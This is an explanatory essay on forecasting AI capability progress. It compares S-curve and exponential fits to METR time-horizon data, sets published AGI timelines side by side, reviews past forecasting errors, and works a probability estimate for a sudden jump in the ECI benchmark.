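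The base component represents what a model can do without reasoning training, and each component follows its own S-curve over time. Because the components multiply, growth in reasoning can make up for slowing growth in the base, and the total looks like one steady exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth weakens each time a curve passes its inflection point, and the total levels off after the last curve does so. So if lines of research combine in this way and mature one after another, they produce a fairly smooth trend, followed by a plateau if no new line appears.

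They fitted the model to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025. The fit put the base component's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component's at 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

| Curve | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 |
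| Two flexible curves multiplied | 512 |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 |
| One S-curve | 27 |

These errors are weak evidence for a plateau, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. They tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it, and the two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's. They also chose the single S-curve to minimise this error. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for early and recent models. Errors in the horizon itself depend almost entirely on the last few models, which have by far the longest horizons.

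Later models soon overtook the single S-curve. Its inflection point, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, is 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2.3 hours, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, the curve's ceiling is below 4.6 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper is dated. METR had changed its tests by then, but the change raised GPT-5's estimate by only a little over half, far too little to explain the difference.

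The two-part model also started too low. METR's exponential doubles every seven months, so starting from the newest model in the data, at about 2.7 hours, it reaches less than six hours by early July 2026.

The predicted plateau is harder to test because METR's tasks no longer give reliable results for the newest models, but the ECI allows an indirect check. In the formula, the reasoning component is at half its ceiling in June 2026 and the base component is above half, so neither can double again and the horizon can grow less than fourfold after that. At roughly five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, that is less than ten points. The best score rose by about 11.5 points between early August and Claude Fable 5.2's release in November, if Fable's provisional score is right. This counts against the plateau, though the conversion is rough and may not hold for models this strong.

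Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough as large as reasoning came along, and they left it to others to judge whether one would. Unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as such a breakthrough, a defender could reconcile almost any continued progress with the forecast, for example by saying that AI's help with AI research is the breakthrough.

Researchers also disagree about how much progress depends on breakthroughs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most gains in efficiency to many incremental changes. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain up to 2023 to two large changes. If they are right, a plateau and a jump are both more likely, because progress depends on whether researchers find another large change.

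### What the published dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of much faster progress on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

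METR's study of Anthropic influenced the group more than any other evidence. They calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and then extend several trends. The trend in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's own model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match that factor. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so the dates are not independent confirmations.

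The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with outstanding forecasting records ("superforecasters"), got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of general AI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

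Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, bases its questions about general AI on specific tests. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the "first general AI system" has a longer and harder Turing test and includes assembling a model car.

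| Forecast | What has to exist | Main condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
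| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes four tests | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | None | Median October 2032 |

The second and third rows describe similar systems, but their dates are more than twenty years apart. A small part of the gap exists because the experts answered before METR published its study. The deeper disagreement is over whether AI that can do AI research will soon be able to do everything else.

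Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually argue that other fields will delay it, for example because data from those fields are hard to collect. METR's findings are not evidence for or against that argument. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments explains some of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI contributed less to it.

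Evidence from ordinary work also favours later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart would imply. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark them. His critique uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so both findings could be correct.

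Other forecasts fall in between. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

An early date doesn't imply a jump, because fast, steady progress could also reach the milestone early. Lifland and colleagues find that a straight-line extension of recent progress would reach their superhuman researcher milestone by about the end of 2027. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual change, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. That is compatible with his earlier argument, which allowed for very fast progress. A late date doesn't rule out a jump either, because capability could jump in 2028 and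 still be decades short of the milestone.

### How forecasters have been wrong

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past eighteen months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd chose and scored the forecasts himself, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

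*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At these rates, six months of progress in the scenario took eight or nine months in reality.

The same group's later forecasts have moved back and forth:

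- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described "huge weaknesses" in using METR's time horizon for this purpose. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any would. They added estimates based on programmers' productivity and on revenue.
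- In November, they reported an acceleration to which even their most aggressive model had given a chance of less than 4%.

One surprise of that size doesn't prove the model was bad, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in twenty-five. But a forecaster who has recently been wrong in both directions should give wide ranges.

These errors were mostly about speed, and they are little evidence about jumps. Suppose someone in late 2024 had expected the ECI to keep rising by 6.4 points a year when the new rate was 14. A year later the forecast would have been 7.6 points too low, more than a year of progress at the old rate, even if the ECI had risen by the same small amount every month.

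### An estimate for one question

The earlier question about the ECI asks whether the best score will rise by at least 17.5 points within some three months of 2027 or 2028. The following estimate shows how to get from lines of research to a probability. **Every input is an assumption, and nobody has measured any of them.**

There are six lines to consider: reinforcement learning on checkable problems, inference compute, latent reasoning, proof checkers, external notes and learning in the weights. Suppose that each has a 3% chance per year of causing a qualifying jump by itself. If they are independent, the chance of at least one jump in a year is

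1 − (1 − 0.03)⁶ ≈ 17%

If all six lines depend on the same better base model and can only succeed together, the answer is 3%, the same as for a single line. The number of lines therefore makes no difference here, though it matters a great deal in the first case.

Two smaller advances might also cause a jump together. Six lines make 15 pairs. For each pair, assume the following:

1. Each line has a 20% chance per year of a moderate advance, so both have one in the same year 4% of the time.
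2. If both advances come at random times in the year, they fall within three months of each other about 44% of the time.
3. One such pair in ten is complementary enough to reach the threshold.

Multiplying these gives 0.175% a year for one pair. The chance that at least one of the 15 pairs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00175)¹⁵ ≈ 2.6%

The table combines both terms over the question's two-year period. One column is for the case where all the lines of research succeed or fail together, and it leaves out pairs because they add nothing in that case. The last column averages the two columns before it, for a forecaster who can't tell whether the lines are independent.

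| Yearly chance for each line | Independent lines | Independent lines and pairs | Lines that succeed only together | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 34% | 6% | 20% |
| 1% | 11% | 16% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.3% | 4% | 8% | 1% | 5% |

The chance for each line is the least certain of these inputs and changes the result the most. The estimate from the history of technology was about 5% over two years, with a defensible range of 0.4% to 13%, which favours the lower two rows. If the releases of o1-mini and o1 count as a jump, AI's own record has one event between March 2023 and November 2026, which would suggest a chance of about 42% over two years. But that case is borderline, and the same rise would not meet today's threshold. The middle row is a reasonable compromise and gives 9%.

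Herd's argument mainly concerns the third step for pairs, where the experiments provide the least evidence. If four pairs in ten were complementary enough, the figure for independent lines and pairs in the middle row would rise from 16% to 28%. The second step may also be too strict in requiring both advances to appear within the same three months, since an advance can go unused until someone combines it with another, as some of Rainbow's methods did.

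The question could also get the answer yes for reasons unrelated to any combination of lines. A company might hold back its models for eight months or so and then release one far above the public record. Give that 5% over the two years. AI might also speed up research so much that the frontier moves five times as fast as now and gains 17.5 points every three months. Give that 10%. If the three routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

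1 − (0.91 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 22%

Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project might put the last route at 40%, which raises the total to 48%. Someone who thinks other bottlenecks will hold research back might choose 2%, for a total of 15%. So two people can agree about how reasoning and memory combine and still give very different totals. The 9% is the figure to compare with Herd's argument, because the other two routes don't need complementary advances.

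### Signs that should change the estimate

A forecaster can revise the 9% by estimating how much more likely a new piece of evidence would be if a jump were coming than if one weren't. If it would be three times as likely, the odds rise from 9:91 to 27:91, a probability of 23%. If it would be only a third as likely, the probability falls to about 3%.

Several results would justify raising it:

- Researchers vary reasoning training and memory separately in one frontier model, and the two together gain more than expected both in points and as a ratio.
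- An independent team updates a large model's weights every day and finds that each update destroys no more than about 0.01% of its older knowledge.
- A small system that has never imitated human text learns a wide range of new tasks.
- Investors start to put large sums into a method that few groups had worked on.

Others would justify lowering it:

- Companies introduce learning in the weights in stages.
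- Controlled experiments keep finding that combined gains are smaller than the sum of the separate ones.
- Companies release small improvements more often, so that fewer of them accumulate before anyone combines them.

News about the speed of research mostly affects the 10% chance of a fivefold pace. That chance should rise if teams using the newest internal model finish projects much sooner than teams using its predecessor, and fall if new ECI records in the first half of 2027 return to within two points of the old trend. Long delays before a company releases a finished model should raise the 5% figure instead.

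### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one cause several times. A forecaster who treats the reinforcement learning, inference compute and written reasoning of late 2024 as three separate successes will expect too many more successes. Extending the recent trend and then adding AI's current help with research also double-counts, because the trend already includes that help. Opinions can be double-counted too. Lifland and colleagues and Cotra both responded to METR's study, so their forecasts are not two new pieces of evidence that research has sped up.

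Another error is to mistake a gain from a new test setup for progress in the model, as many reports did with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Mixing two editions of the ECI causes a smaller error of the same kind.

People also mix up probabilities for different periods. Six independent lines of research, each with a 3% chance per year, give a combined chance of 17% over one year and 31% over two. Neither figure can be compared with a forecast for 2050 until it is converted to cover the same period. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 needs extra care because it leaves out the 20% chance that no such AI arrives this century.

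Choosing the threshold after seeing the result is harder to notice. Fable 5.2 counts as a jump if the threshold is five months of progress, but as an ordinary fast release if it is a year. A forecaster can avoid this problem by setting the threshold before the next model comes out.
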